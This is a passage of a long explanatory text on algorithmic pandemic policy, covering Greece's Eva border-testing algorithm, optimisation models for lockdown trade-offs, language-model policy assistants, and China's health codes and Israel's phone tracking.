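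By one measure, about 40% of tests went to travellers whom a purely exploitative rule would have skipped. Most of them belonged to types with moderate prevalence, so the tests still had a fair chance of finding infections. But a traveller selected mainly for exploration gave up a day or two of her holiday partly so that officials could learn about people who had not yet arrived.

### How many more infections Eva found

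Eva's designers knew how many infections it found but had to estimate how many another rule would have found with the same number of tests. They did this by reweighting Eva's results.

Suppose 1,000 people arrive from country A and 4,000 from country B. Eva tests 600 from A and finds 12 infections, and tests 400 from B and finds 2. Random testing with the same 1,000 tests would cover 20% of each group. That is a third of Eva's coverage of A and twice its coverage of B, so random testing should find about 4 infections in each, or 8 against Eva's 14. This technique, called inverse propensity weighting, doesn't require Eva's prevalence estimates to be right. It works here because Eva chose travellers at random within each type and kept testing low-risk types.

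The table gives the results for the peak season (August and September) and for October. The ± figures are in percentage points.

| Alternative rule | Infections found, as share of Eva's, peak | Eva's advantage, peak | Infections found, as share of Eva's, October | Eva's advantage, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 54.1% (±8.7) | 1.85 times | 73.4% (±11.0) | 1.36 times |
| By national cases per capita | 69.0% (±9.4) | 1.45 times | 91.5% (±11.7) | 1.09 times |
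| By national deaths per capita | 72.7% (±10.6) | 1.37 times | 88.8% (±10.5) | 1.13 times |
| By national share of tests positive | 79.7% (±9.3) | 1.25 times | 87.1% (±10.4) | 1.14 times |

Eva's advantage shrank in October because fewer travellers arrived and Greece could test 31% of them instead of 18%. Targeting helps most when tests are scarce, and it doesn't help at all if a country can test everyone. Eva's October gains over the rules based on national statistics were also small compared with their margins of error, even allowing for the designers' deliberately cautious way of calculating those margins, so Eva may have had no real advantage over those rules by then.

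Nature published a peer-reviewed version in September 2021, and the main figures did not change. Scimex's *We could improve COVID-19 border control with machine learning* (2021) also reports that Eva found 1.85 times as many infections as random testing and 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as testing based on national statistics. The 1.85 was the average for peak season, and Eva found two to four times as many infections as random testing only at the busiest times. The Batch's *Who Needs a Covid Test?* (2021) wrongly reports four times as many in peak season and 1.85 times as many outside it.

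Eva probably still missed about two-thirds of infected travellers, who then entered the country. Random testing of 18% of arrivals would catch about 18% of those infected, and 1.85 times that is about a third. Greece went back into lockdown as the tourist season ended, but the virus was also spreading inside the country, so the lockdown doesn't show that Eva failed. The study measured infections found at the border and did not measure how much illness was prevented.

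The people who built Eva also evaluated it. Five of the preprint's nine authors disclosed that they sat on Greece's national COVID-19 task force, and a sixth that they were an unpaid adviser to the government. Some of their choices worked against Eva, such as giving the rival rules national statistics that had been cleaned up with hindsight. The data available in real time were much worse, and Spain once reported a large negative number of daily deaths to correct an earlier total. They may also have helped Eva by comparing it with three simple rules that each used one statistic, since a rule combining several might have done better. They published their code and aggregated data, so outsiders can check part of the analysis, but the detailed records stay with the Greek government for privacy reasons.

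Eva's designers also claim that national statistics are nearly useless for predicting infection among travellers. They trained models on two weeks of reported cases, deaths and tests to predict whether a country's travellers had a prevalence above 0.5%. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, these models scored between 0.50 and 0.52. Adding the country's identity as an input raised the score to 0.62. Tourists differ from the people who stay at home; German visitors to Greece, for example, were younger than German adults in general. In the largest cluster of countries, reported cases also lagged infections among travellers by about nine days.

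But the claim fits poorly with the table. In peak season, testing by national positivity rates would have found nearly one and a half times as many infections as testing at random, which could hardly happen if the rates carried no information. One possible explanation is that the models had to predict Eva's estimates, which were themselves uncertain for countries that sent few travellers. The results support using data from travellers when a country has them, but don't show that a country without such data should ignore national statistics.

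### What the software decided and what officials kept

Border agents chose another 0.6% of arrivals to test on their own initiative, but Eva selected everyone else who was tested, without an official deciding each case. If two in every thousand tests were positive, about eleven of a day's 5,400 tests found an infection, and the other travellers tested spent a day or two in isolation although they were uninfected. By the threshold formula, this is worthwhile only if the harm averted by catching one infected traveller is at least about 500 times the burden of isolating an uninfected one. That may well be true when isolation means a short wait in a holiday apartment, but a seasonal worker who misses his first two shifts might disagree.

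Eva had no fixed risk threshold. Greece's General Secretariat of Public Health set the number of tests available at each point of entry, and Eva always allocated all of them, so the cut-off fell wherever the tests ran out. The most important moral decision about testing was therefore how many tests to provide, which in practice depended heavily on laboratory capacity. Eva was designed to find as many infected travellers as possible over the season with those tests. Its objective did not account for the burden of isolation or the number of people an infected traveller was likely to meet.

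Eva also selected people by group, so someone from Madrid who had hardly left her flat for a month was as likely to be chosen as a neighbour who had been to three parties, if they landed at the same airport. Their chances could differ a lot if they landed at different airports, because some had many more tests per arrival than others. On one typical day, the traveller type with the lowest estimated risk received a large number of tests because its travellers came through an entry point with plenty of testing capacity. This is hard to reconcile with WHO's principle that people who pose comparable risks should face the same restrictions, although moving tests between remote islands would have been difficult.

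When WBUR asked about discrimination, Bastani replied that algorithms like Eva could reduce bias because they rely on actual outcomes, whereas officials may rely on prejudice. She has a point. Eva used the share of tests that were positive, not the number, so testing a group more heavily did not by itself make the group look riskier. Eva also kept testing groups with low estimates, which could reveal mistakes. But accurate estimates don't settle whether it is fair to treat someone according to the average for her region, especially if region is correlated with poverty or ethnicity. The best defence of group selection at the Greek border is probably that the burden was small and the government had little information about individuals.

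Officials kept more control over grey-listing, which required everyone from a country to show a negative PCR test before arrival. Eva's estimates identified candidate countries, and a prevalence of about 0.5% was typically enough to start a discussion. The COVID-19 task force then considered the country, and the prime minister's office reviewed and authorised the decision. Greece grey-listed ten countries that summer, including Spain, Belgium, Sweden and Poland. Only the Netherlands came off the list before Eva stopped operating.

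Bastani and colleagues estimate that a week after a country was grey-listed, arrivals from it were on average 39% lower than they would otherwise have been, and prevalence among those who still came was 44% lower. If these averages applied to 1,000 travellers from a hypothetical country with a prevalence of 0.5%, grey-listing would reduce the number of arrivals to 610 and the number infected from five to one or two. About 120 people would stay away for each infected arrival prevented, and everyone who still came would have to find and pay for a test. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the strain on contact tracers, the income of hotel staff, and how much it matters that someone can't visit her parents.

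The designers estimate that early grey-listing kept out additional infected travellers, equal in number to 6.7% of those Eva found at the border in peak season. Nature Asia gives the same figure for the published version. The estimate relies on a modelled scenario in which Greece grey-listed the same countries nine days later, the typical lag in national case data. It is less certain than the comparisons of testing rules because it depends on predicting how many people would have travelled and how many of them would have been infected.

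In theory, the designers could have calculated an optimal cut-off for grey-listing if they had known how many lost visits officials would accept to prevent one infected arrival. They found such preferences hard to elicit, and officials wanted the flexibility to consider other factors. The companion paper describes the same problem in choosing which laboratories should serve which ports. More delivery routes meant slightly more infections found but higher transport costs. Officials were "reluctant or unable" to state how much money finding one more infection was worth, so the designers built a tool that displayed the alternatives, from 31 routes to 43, and let officials choose.

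That choice still implied a rough value for finding an infection. An official who rejects extra routes has decided that the extra infections found don't justify adding them, even if she would never write down a figure. Leaving the value unstated has advantages, because grey-listing is diplomatically sensitive and a formula might have missed something that an experienced official would notice. But other people can't easily check whether the decisions were consistent. Germans could read the thresholds for their curfews in the statute and challenge them in court. If Greece had grey-listed one country at 0.6% and spared another at 0.7%, a hotel owner who lost bookings would have needed to know which other factors explained the difference.

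### Data the designers left out, and methods officials could follow

Before designing the algorithm, the team met lawyers, epidemiologists and policymakers to decide what the form could legally and ethically ask. They followed the principle of data minimisation, which means collecting only the personal data needed for a stated purpose. The form asked for origin, age and gender because early research suggested that these might predict infection. The team left out occupation, which might also have helped predict infection, because they considered it too invasive.

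Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that this involved a trade-off between privacy and effectiveness. A nurse from a crowded hospital and a programmer who worked at home could be in the same type despite very different risks, so some tests went to people unlikely to be infected when they might have found an infection in someone else. The number is unknown because measuring it would have required data that the designers chose not to collect. But age and gender turned out to add nothing to the targeting, so a version of Eva with stricter privacy limits could have left them out and selected the same people.

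The government kept control of the personal data, which the Ministry of Digital Governance processed on behalf of the civil protection authority. The algorithm received only pseudonymised or aggregated records, and the researchers could maintain the code but had no access to the databases. The civil protection ministry also combined travellers' destinations with Eva's estimates to find parts of Greece where infections were likely to arrive. It could then send mobile testing teams there and, if it thought necessary, tighten distancing rules, so residents of a popular island could face restrictions partly because of forms that tourists had filled in.

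The designers also wanted officials to understand where the estimates came from, so they gave up some more flexible methods. To show why, they used gradient boosting, a popular technique that combines many small decision trees and often predicts very accurately. They trained a model on 67,154 records, added one fictional infected traveller from Country A, and trained it again. The estimate for Country B fell by 81%, and the estimate for Country G rose sixfold. Country B's original estimate was above 3%, high enough to prompt talks about its travel rules, so a single unrelated case could have changed the outcome.

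With empirical Bayes, one extra positive mainly raises the estimate for its own type. Bastani and colleagues prove that, as the number of types grows, it never lowers anyone else's. (For their analysis of grey-listing after the fact, they did use gradient boosting, where such instability could distort a research finding but not a country's travel rules.)

Interpretable methods also helped settle a disagreement about exploration. Some officials thought it wasteful to test travellers from countries that looked safe. The designers added a chart to the officials' dashboards that showed each traveller type's estimated prevalence with its confidence interval, and the long intervals made it clear that some types that looked safe might not be. They chose Gittins indices for a similar reason. Thompson sampling, a common alternative, uses random numbers to decide what to try next, which makes it harder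 to explain why one country received more tests than another on a given day.

All this made Eva easier to understand for the officials who used it. A traveller in isolation needs a simpler explanation, such as that the system selected her partly because of where she came from and partly by chance. She also needs to know whom to contact if the form listed the wrong region.

### After the summer of 2020

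Greece stopped using Eva once vaccines arrived and tests became easier to obtain, one of the researchers told The Batch. By autumn 2021, every visitor had to show proof of vaccination or a negative test. This moved the cost of testing from the state to the traveller and applied one rule to nearly everyone, so Greece no longer had to choose which groups to test.

Eva's software would be cheap to reuse. The computing cost between $17 and $25 a day, and the designers released the code for other countries to adapt. They worked without pay, according to Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania health-policy institute where Bastani is a fellow. The operation around the software is expensive, since it includes arrival forms, laboratories and hundreds of staff at the ports. In June 2022 WBUR reported that Canada and several European countries had approached the team, and that Eva would need adjusting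 to each country's privacy and immigration policies. WBUR did not name any other border where Eva was in use. Bastani was also working in Sierra Leone, but on supply chains for vaccines and essential medicines rather than travel restrictions.

Another country would benefit most from such a system early in a pandemic, when it has many arrivals and few tests. The disease must also be common enough among travellers for testing to find it. If only one traveller in 100,000 were infected, 500 tests on each type of traveller every fortnight would almost always find no infections, and the algorithm would have hardly any basis for comparing countries.

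## Optimising restrictions for a whole population

Eva selected which of a day's arrivals to test. Governments also had to decide how strict to be with everybody, including whether to close offices, when to shut a border and how long to keep people at home. Since 2020, researchers have built programs that search for the best such policy, but somebody has to define "best".

### How the search works

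Such a program uses an epidemic model to predict what would happen under a given set of restrictions, and an optimiser to look for the restrictions with the best predicted result.

The model keeps a running description of the epidemic, called its state. In the classic SIR model, the state is the number of people who are susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R). Every day some susceptible people catch the infection:

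new infections = β × S × I ÷ N

Here N is the population and β measures how easily the virus spreads. Restrictions lower β, but they also have costs, which the model has to predict as well. The objective then adds up the harms over the whole period:

total harm = sum over all days of (w × new infections + restricted person-days)

A restricted person-day is one person kept from work or travel for one day. The weight w is the number of restricted person-days that one infection counts for.

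Suppose a city is choosing between two policies. Policy A leads to 1,000 infections and 400,000 restricted person-days, and policy B leads to 3,000 infections and 100,000 restricted person-days. A prevents 2,000 more infections but adds 300,000 restricted person-days, or 150 for each infection prevented. If w, the number of restricted person-days counted as equal in harm to one infection, is 100, A's total harm is 500,000 and B's is 400,000, so the optimiser picks B. If w is 200, the totals are 600,000 and 700,000, so it picks A. Better data might correct the infection figures, but the choice depends on whether preventing one infection is worth 150 restricted person-days, which is again a moral decision.

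The formula contains other, less obvious moral choices. Like the threshold formula for individuals, it does not account for who bears the burdens. It also leaves out infections after some final day, so a short horizon can make postponing an outbreak look wise.

Optimal control uses the model's equations to calculate a path of restrictions from the first day to the last. Reinforcement learning, the method behind Eva, instead produces a rule that responds to the state, such as tightening restrictions when infections rise. Eva learned from real test results, but researchers train programs that set restrictions in simulation, because nobody can run a real epidemic thousands of times. The programs are trained to maximise a reward, which is usually the objective with its sign reversed, so the weights matter equally in both methods.

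The importance of the values placed on lives and jobs is clearest in a very simple model. Zeytoon-Nejad and Hasnain (2022), in *The coronavirus trade-off*, have a government maximise the total value of lives and jobs saved, along a curve of possible combinations. With their curve, the best ratio of lives to jobs is proportional to the value of a life divided by the value of a job. They value a job at a year's pay. For a life, they mention the nearly $500,000 that the US government paid the families of soldiers killed in Iraq or Afghanistan, and the $9.6 million that the US Department of Transportation used in 2016. Replacing the first figure with the second raises the "optimal" ratio about nineteenfold.

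### Stricter rules for older people

*Optimal Targeted Lockdowns in a Multigroup SIR Model* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov et al., 2021) is one of the best-known applications of optimal control to COVID-19. It divides American adults into three age groups and assumes that infection kills 0.1% of those aged 20 to 49, 1% of those aged 50 to 64 and 6% of those over 65. In the model, a planner sets a level of lockdown for each group on each day until a vaccine arrives after a year and a half. A full lockdown reduces a person's contacts by 75%, and people working from home produce 40% of their normal output. At most 70% of people under 65 can be in lockdown at once, because the rest do essential work.

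The planner minimises economic losses plus a weight times the number of deaths. Acemoglu and colleagues solved this problem repeatedly with different weights to trace the best available trade-offs between economic losses and deaths. The table shows some of these trade-offs for a uniform lockdown and for one that treats only the over-65s differently.

| Policy | Economic loss, share of a year's GDP | Deaths, all adults | Aged 20–49 | Aged 50–64 | Aged 65+ |
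|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, priority on lives | 25.9% | 0.10% | 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.38% |
| Targeted, priority on lives | 17.6% | 0.10% | 0.01% | 0.14% | 0.27% |
| Uniform, priority on the economy | 10.0% | 0.72% | 0.05% | 0.46% | 2.75% |
| Targeted, priority on the economy | 10.0% | 0.27% | 0.04% | 0.37% | 0.73% |

Targeting saves about eight percentage points of GDP for the same number of deaths, or prevents more than half the deaths for the same economic loss. Giving the two younger groups different rules as well adds almost no benefit. When testing and measures to keep the age groups apart are added, the cost of holding deaths to 0.1% falls to 4.8% of GDP. If the model is roughly right, these results strengthen Savulescu's case for restricting older people more.

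But the totals in the first two rows conceal a difference in who dies. Under both policies 0.1% of adults die, yet under the targeted one the death rate among people aged 50 to 64 more than doubles. The extra deaths in this group almost exactly offset the lives saved among the over-65s. This exchange makes no difference to an objective that counts deaths, but it is a loss if the objective counts years of life, because the people who now die had longer left to live.

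The results are also very sensitive to the weight on deaths. The weight for the first row implies a value of $3.8 million for the life of an average young person, and the weight for the third row implies $2.8 million. Raising the value of a life by about a third therefore reduces mortality under the planner's policy from 0.72% to 0.1%. At the higher value the planner waits for the vaccine, while at the lower value it lets infections spread slowly until herd immunity, when so many people are immune that the epidemic dies out.

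Keeping the weight on deaths fixed can also have an unwelcome effect. When Acemoglu and colleagues let the planner target restrictions but left the weight as it was in the first row, mortality rose from 0.1% to 0.26%, while the economic loss fell to between 10% and 13% (the article's text and figure give different values). Targeting let the planner reduce the economic loss with fewer additional deaths than before, and the planner used most of the gain to protect the economy. A minister who approved the weight after seeing the first result might not approve of the second.

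Almost all of the economic loss in the model is lost output. A retired widow produces nothing whether or not she is confined, so the main version includes no loss from keeping her indoors for eighteen months. When Acemoglu and colleagues added a personal loss from lockdown for everyone, equal to 30% of a younger person's wage, targeting still helped about as much. This supports the general finding, but the 30% is itself a moral judgement about what company and freedom are worth to her.

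The numbers are much less dependable. A 2020 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *A multi-risk SIR model with optimally targeted lockdown*, quotes the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, in which 1.83% of adults died even under a uniform lockdown costing 24.3% of GDP. In the published version, 0.1% die under a uniform lockdown with a similar cost. Among other changes, the researchers assumed that masks and basic hygiene slowed transmission. In their slides, *Optimal Targeted Lockdowns in a Multi-Group SIR Model*, they call the work "not a literal policy prescription", which seems the right way to read it.

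### Leaving the trade-off to officials

An optimiser can also return several policies for officials to choose from. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form a Pareto front.

In the city's case, suppose policy C leads to 2,200 infections and 280,000 person-days, and policy D to 3,200 infections and 150,000 person-days. D is worse than B on both counts, so nobody who cares only about these two harms should choose it. A, B and C form the front. Yet the optimiser would never pick C, whatever the weight, because C beats A only if an infection counts for less than 100 person-days and beats B only if it counts for more than 225. An official might still have good reason to want C, for instance if the hospitals can't cope with 3,000 infections and the budget for sick pay runs out at 300,000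 days. *Exploring the Pareto front of multi-objective COVID-19 mitigation policies using reinforcement learning* (2022) points out that earlier work relied on weighted sums, which can miss policies like C, and uses a method that can find them. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Pandemic Intervention Policies with MORL* (2025) continues this approach (MORL stands for multi-objective reinforcement learning).

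Evolutionary search is another way to build a front. Early in the pandemic, Miikkulainen, Francon and colleagues used one model to predict cases and a population of small programs, called prescriptors, to propose restrictions (*From Prediction to Prescription*, 2020). In each round, the computer kept the prescriptors with the best trade-offs between cases and cost, then combined and slightly altered them to make the next generation. Early results suggested that workplace and school restrictions mattered most, although the researchers warned that their data were limited. *Discovering Effective Policies for Land-Use Planning with Neuroevolution* (2023) reports that the search later favoured alternating restrictions over time, and then public information and masks.

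This work led to the XPRIZE Pandemic Response Challenge, a competition held in 2020 and 2021. *Unlocking the Potential of Global Human Expertise* (Meyerson, Francon and colleagues, 2024) reports that 102 teams from 23 countries took part. The teams had to propose 90-day schedules for 235 countries and regions, using twelve measures that included workplace closures, stay-at-home orders and limits on international travel. A single region had about 10^620 possible schedules, too many to check one by one.

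The teams submitted 169 prescriptors, ranging from simple decision rules to epidemiological models. After the competition, Meyerson and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate each one and used the imitations as the first generation of an evolutionary search. After 100 generations, the evolved policies beat about three-quarters of the front formed by the imitations. Searches that began with random networks did worse, so the human ideas helped.

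Nobody tried these policies on a real population. A predictor estimated how many cases each policy would produce, and its estimates were used both to guide the evolution and to score the results. Some of the improvement may therefore come from exploiting the predictor's mistakes. Meyerson and colleagues also report that officials with a fixed limit on strictness would choose an evolved policy nearly 100% of the time. To estimate this, they assumed officials would want the same levels of strictness that governments had imposed.

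A front is still better for a minister than a single answer, because it shows what must be given up for each further reduction in infections. Greek officials had found a similar display useful when choosing laboratory routes. But the front depends on what someone has already chosen to measure. In the XPRIZE challenge, cost meant the strictness of the rules, weighted by a relative cost that the user supplied for each measure. If the user set the cost of school closures too low, every policy on the front would close schools too readily, and the officials comparing the policies would have no way to tell.

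### Weights inferred from past decisions

Instead of asking governments for their weights, researchers can try to work them out from what governments did. The AI Economist, a research project at the software company Salesforce, took this approach. Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021), in *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, simulated the pandemic in the 50 US states and Washington, D.C. Each state government could change the strictness of its restrictions once every 28 days, and the federal government could change the size of its payments to citizens every 90 days. All of them learned through reinforcement learning, with the same kind of objective:

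F = α × H + (1 − α) × E

H is a health index based on deaths, and E is an economic index based on output. A state that stays fully open scores 0 on health and 1 on the economy, and a state that closes as much as possible scores the reverse. The weight α is the priority given to health.

To infer α, Trott and colleagues assumed that each state had done as well as it could for its own priorities. They drew a curve of possible outcomes through the two extremes and the state's actual result, then looked for the α that made this result the best point on the curve. Suppose the curve is E = √(1 − H). A state with H = 0.75 and E = 0.5 would have an α of 0.50. A state with H = 0.36 and E = 0.8 would have an α of about 0.38, so it apparently cared less about health.

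With the inferred weights, the learned policies raised national welfare by 4.7% compared with the real ones, and they did better in 33 of the 51 jurisdictions. They were stricter at first and relaxed sooner, which led to fewer deaths but higher average unemployment. They also cut federal payments from $630 billion to $35 billion. This last result is questionable because unemployment in the simulation affects everyone in a state alike, so paying a worker who has lost his job does no more good than paying anyone else. The amount also depended heavily on the weights, rising to $4.4 trillion when the researchers quadrupled the federal government's relative priority on health.

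Inferred weights have the advantage of coming from elected governments rather than an unelected programmer. They also make the comparison fair, because governments are judged by the priorities that show their decisions in the best light. Inferred weights could also expose inconsistency. If a ministry's decisions imply that an infection is worth 40 person-days in one town and 400 in another, the ministry should be able to explain the difference.

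Past restrictions are often a poor record of what governments valued. A governor who closed businesses late may have cared little about deaths, or may have believed a forecast that few people would die. He may also have lacked tests, lost a court case or given way to his coalition partners, as Italy's government partly did over its age limit for vaccination. The method reduces all of this to a single number that is meant to represent a priority. Even a perfect record would show only what those in power wanted. If a government had ignored the safety of migrant workers in 2020, an optimiser using its weights would continue to ignore it.

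So inferred weights have no moral authority of their own. They are probably best used to show officials what their past choices imply and ask whether they stand by them. Trott and colleagues largely agree. They write that real-world use should begin by specifying priorities, with input from representative stakeholders, and they don't endorse using their learned policies for policymaking.

### When speed matters

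The best technical argument for optimisers starts with the speed of an epidemic. If infections double every four days, they more than triple between one weekly cabinet meeting and the next. A program can compare thousands of policies overnight and apply the same standard every time, regardless of which mayors know the minister. Human decision-makers often weigh harms without telling anyone how, but a program can't run until somebody writes down a weight for each harm, which gives residents and courts something specific to dispute.

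A recent model of border closures supports the point about speed. *Introduced cases, spread of infection in a community and travel control measures* (Arino, Djuikem and Hurford, 2026) simulates an outbreak in one place (the exporter) and the arrival of infected travellers from there in another (the importer). Some travellers are still incubating the virus and some infections go undetected. If the importer does nothing, on average 49.4% of its population catches the virus.

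In one set of simulations, the importer bans all travel once it has detected a certain number of cases at home. Even if it acts on the very first case, the ban begins around day 73 on average and reduces infections by 73%. If it waits for 11 cases, the reduction is below 20%. A ban based on cases in the exporter does far better. If it starts within the first few days, it reduces infections by more than 98%, and waiting for over 60 cases there still beats acting on the first case at home. Arino and colleagues conclude that local triggers almost always come too late. (A 73% reduction may sound like a success, but it is an average over thousands of runs, and probably combines many in which the virus never took hold with others in which the ban made little difference.)

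Gentler measures were no substitute for an early ban. Testing travellers before departure barely changed the result, because it misses people still incubating the virus. Quarantine after arrival worked only if it started early and prevented more than about 80% of transmission from travellers. This makes it harder to identify the least restrictive measure, because a mild measure that fails may lead to a lockdown later.

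The model supports acting early, which doesn't necessarily require AI. Arino and colleagues compared triggers based on total cases, weekly cases and the estimated reproduction number (how many people each infected person infects), and found that the ban's effect depended on its date, whichever indicator triggered it. A one-line rule about cases abroad would be as fast as any optimiser if it had been approved beforehand.

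The model also leaves out most of what makes an early ban hard to justify. Every simulation begins with an outbreak in the exporter, so the results don't show how often a country would close its border because of a cluster that was about to die out anyway. The model doesn't count the harm of separated families or lost work, and it uses no empirical data. A country that expects an immediate ban when it reports its first cases also has a reason to report them late, which would weaken the signal the rule depends on.

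A policy that is best for one place can make things worse elsewhere. *Mobility-Informed Coupling of ABM, PDE, and ODE Models for Pandemic Simulation* (2026) simulated a pandemic in Germany. Stopping travel to and from Berlin reduced cases there, but average cases rose in Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, Saxony and North Rhine-Westphalia. These are averages of only ten runs, so chance may explain some of the increase. An optimiser that counts only Berlin's infections would not account for any increase elsewhere.

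### Language models that propose restrictions

Some recent systems use large language models, the technology behind AI chatbots, to propose restrictions. *Coordinated Pandemic Control with Large Language Model Agents as Policymaking Assistants* (2026) addresses the lack of coordination between regions. Its language-model agents exchange information and agree on limits to travel between regions and which arrivals to screen. A simulation then applies these decisions and reports the new infections to the agents.

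Memon, Su and colleagues (2026), in *EpiWorld*, combine a language model with a forecasting model trained on past epidemics. The language model uses public-health rules and current data to propose measures. The forecasting model predicts how the epidemic would develop in each region under them, and the system stores lessons from the result for later decisions. Across several COVID-19 and influenza datasets, the system reduced cumulative hospitalisations by up to 59%, and by about 16% on average over six language models.

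All these reductions were simulated. Historical records show only what happened under the measures that governments actually took, so researchers have to use a model to estimate the outcome of any other policy. When tested on data unlike its training data, the forecasting model had the smallest errors at epidemic peaks of the methods that Memon and colleagues compared. That is encouraging, but predicting a peak is easier than predicting how it would have changed under different rules. In past data, restrictions and voluntary caution usually arrived together, so a model's estimate of a curfew's effect may include a fall in infections that happened because frightened people were already staying at home.

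The language model must also work within fixed constraints, including a check that restrictions are proportionate. The check returns yes or no, so someone has to turn the judgement about a fair balance into a test that software can run. The test may help rule out absurd proposals, but officials should know what threshold it uses and who set it. Memon and colleagues intend the system to advise public-health authorities, whose experts would have to approve its recommendations.

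### Hidden assumptions and forecast error

Models of social welfare contain unstated ethical assumptions, so policymakers may never examine them. Vanadia and Shaw (2022), in *Utilitarianism on the front lines*, call this the "hidden assumptions" problem. One such assumption is how to count deaths. In March 2020, Italy's society of intensive-care doctors advised that hospitals might eventually need an age limit for intensive care, so that scarce beds went to patients likely to survive and live longer. That month, the civil rights office of the US health department warned against "ruthless utilitarianism" in rationing care. Setting an optimiser to minimise deaths rather than lost years of life means taking a side in that dispute, although a report could describe either goal as "reducing mortality".

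Publishing the objective would expose some of these assumptions, but it would help less with harms that nobody thought to measure, such as missed cancer diagnoses, violence at home or children who never catch up at school. Data on such harms often arrive years after the decision. Officials can add a rough estimate, which is usually better than the zero that the model would otherwise use.

People also change their behaviour in response to policy. Acemoglu and colleagues warn that if a government introduces more testing, people may take fewer precautions, so the relationships in the model no longer hold. Trott and colleagues assume that a given level of strictness always has the same effect, but acknowledge that people may comply less with a second lockdown than with the first. An optimiser that doesn't account for this fatigue will tend to use strict measures too freely early on, because in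 its model they will work just as well later.

Simulations are also subject to ordinary forecast error. When Trott and colleagues ran theirs into 2021, it explained 54% of the variance in unemployment but only 35% of the variance in deaths. Their policies still outperformed the real ones in most tests with altered assumptions about transmission and unemployment. But those tests varied only the strength of effects already in the simulation, which did not include the spread of infection between states.

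Forecast error can change which policy a given set of values supports. Suppose policy B is estimated to cause 3,000 infections, but the true number could be anywhere from 2,000 to 6,000. At 2,000, policy A loses 300 person-days for each infection it prevents. At 6,000, it loses only 60. Someone who thinks preventing an infection is worth 400 person-days should choose A in either case, and someone who thinks it is worth 40 should choose B. For anyone whose figure is between 60 and 300, the right choice depends on the forecast. They most need to know this, and an optimiser that reports only the best policy leaves it out.

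## Compulsory systems that restrict individuals

Most of those optimisers were only ever applied to simulated people. Governments imposed simpler systems on real people, which checked personal data against a rule to determine whether a named person could board a train or go to work. China's health codes and Israel's phone tracking are the best-documented examples.

### From personal data to a colour

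China's health code was a QR code on a phone, coloured green, yellow or red. On 6 February 2020 the city of Hangzhou set out to build one with the technology company Alibaba so that employees could return to work, and residents were using it within a week. *Decoding China's COVID-19 Health Code Apps* (Zhang, 2022) reports that all 31 provincial governments adopted such codes in 39 days. Most cities ran their own version, so a traveller might need several.

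To register, people entered their name, identity number, symptoms, and recent travel and contacts. The program combined their answers with official records. Zhang found in the published specification that Hangzhou's system could use lists of close contacts, risk levels by region and location data from China's three main phone operators. It could also use credit information, which has no clear connection to infection, and a database of "key populations", a term the specification did not define.

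The authorities did not publish exactly how the program turned all this into a colour. Cong explains in *From Pandemic Control to Data-Driven Governance* that it estimated a person's overall risk of exposure instead of detecting meetings with infected people. That makes a colour almost impossible to refute. A man with a red code may be able to prove that he was never in the same room as a patient, but he can't show that the program overestimated his risk unless he knows its data and assumptions.

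Some cities later gave clearer rules. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai updates rules for health code colors* (2022) lists who received which colour. Red covered people who had tested positive, their contacts, the contacts of those contacts, people in quarantine after returning from abroad, and people from high-risk regions. A positive pooled sample was also enough for a red code, although it doesn't show which person in the pool is infected. Yellow covered, among others, people flagged by "inter-provincial data research" and people who had missed the city's screening.

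*COVID Induced Digital Inequality for Senior Citizens* (2021) describes a stricter practice, in which anyone who missed a compulsory test got a red code until they tested negative. The news site Sixth Tone reports that Minquan county in Henan province gave out red and yellow codes on a large scale so that nobody would miss testing. One woman there got a red code even though she hadn't left home and her housing complex had no cases. Like Slovakia's quarantine for the untested, this practice used a restriction as an incentive to get tested. As a result, a guard at a factory gate couldn't tell whether someone with a red code had the virus or had missed a test.

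### Checks at gates and stations

Under the early rules, a green code allowed free movement, yellow meant seven days of quarantine and red meant fourteen. People had to report normal health in the app every day of the quarantine before the code went back to green.

In *Seeing Like a State, Enacting Like an Algorithm*, Liu (2021) reconstructs the checks from 38 interviews with users in spring 2020. Staff stood at the entrances to offices, housing compounds and supermarkets. They let people with green codes in, stopped everyone else and reported them to the disease-control department. At some entrances, people first had to scan a poster, which recorded their visit.

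No law obliged anyone to use the code, but Cong points out that people needed it to take a bus, buy groceries or go to school. Hangzhou required a health certificate from the app for work in restaurants, hotels, food production and childcare. In Haikou, candidates for teaching posts had to report their health in the app for 14 days in a row before each exam.

The checks depended on many people, who used their own judgement. One of Liu's interviewees had a neighbourhood inspector who often skipped residents he knew, and at one Shanghai compound anyone who spoke the local dialect could walk in unchecked. Other officials restricted people whom the software had cleared. A journalist living near Wuhan got a green code after a month in quarantine, but local officials then sent him a message saying that the colour came from "big data" and that whether he could go out depended on local policy. They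 kept him at home for another two weeks. A retired teacher drove from Harbin to Qingdao with green codes from both cities, but residents reported his number plate, and five officials came to tell him to quarantine.

Liu attributes this strictness to political pressure. Senior officials could be held personally accountable for an outbreak, but an unnecessary quarantine presumably did them very little harm. The resident bore R in the threshold formula and the official bore hardly any of it, so almost any risk seemed to the official enough to justify quarantine.

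People without a working phone had no colour to show. One man's phone broke around the time he finished quarantine, and with no code and little money he walked more than 20 kilometres into the centre of Guangzhou. Some neighbourhood offices gave elderly residents paper certificates, but one woman found that she could not use hers on the underground. Rigid checks could also cause medical harm. *Regulating China's health code system to prepare for future pandemics* (Shen and Wang, 2023) cites a woman in Xi'an who miscarried after a hospital refused her timely admission because her test result had expired. Chinese law already required hospitals to treat critically ill patients immediately.

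### Israel's phone tracking

Israel asked its domestic security service, the Shin Bet, to find people who had been near a patient. The fullest public account is the State Comptroller of Israel's audit, *Use of Security Service's Tech Capability to Assist with Epidemiological Studies*. The Health Ministry sent the service the details of people who had tested positive. The service used phone-location data to retrace their movements over the previous 10 to 14 days and find anyone who had spent at least 15 minutes within two metres of them. The ministry then texted those contacts, who had to quarantine.

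By 3 August 2020 the service had examined the contacts of 43,250 patients and located 499,577 people, nearly 12 per patient. The Comptroller says these people were required to quarantine. That suggests roughly half a million quarantine orders in under four months of operation, though some people may have been counted more than once.

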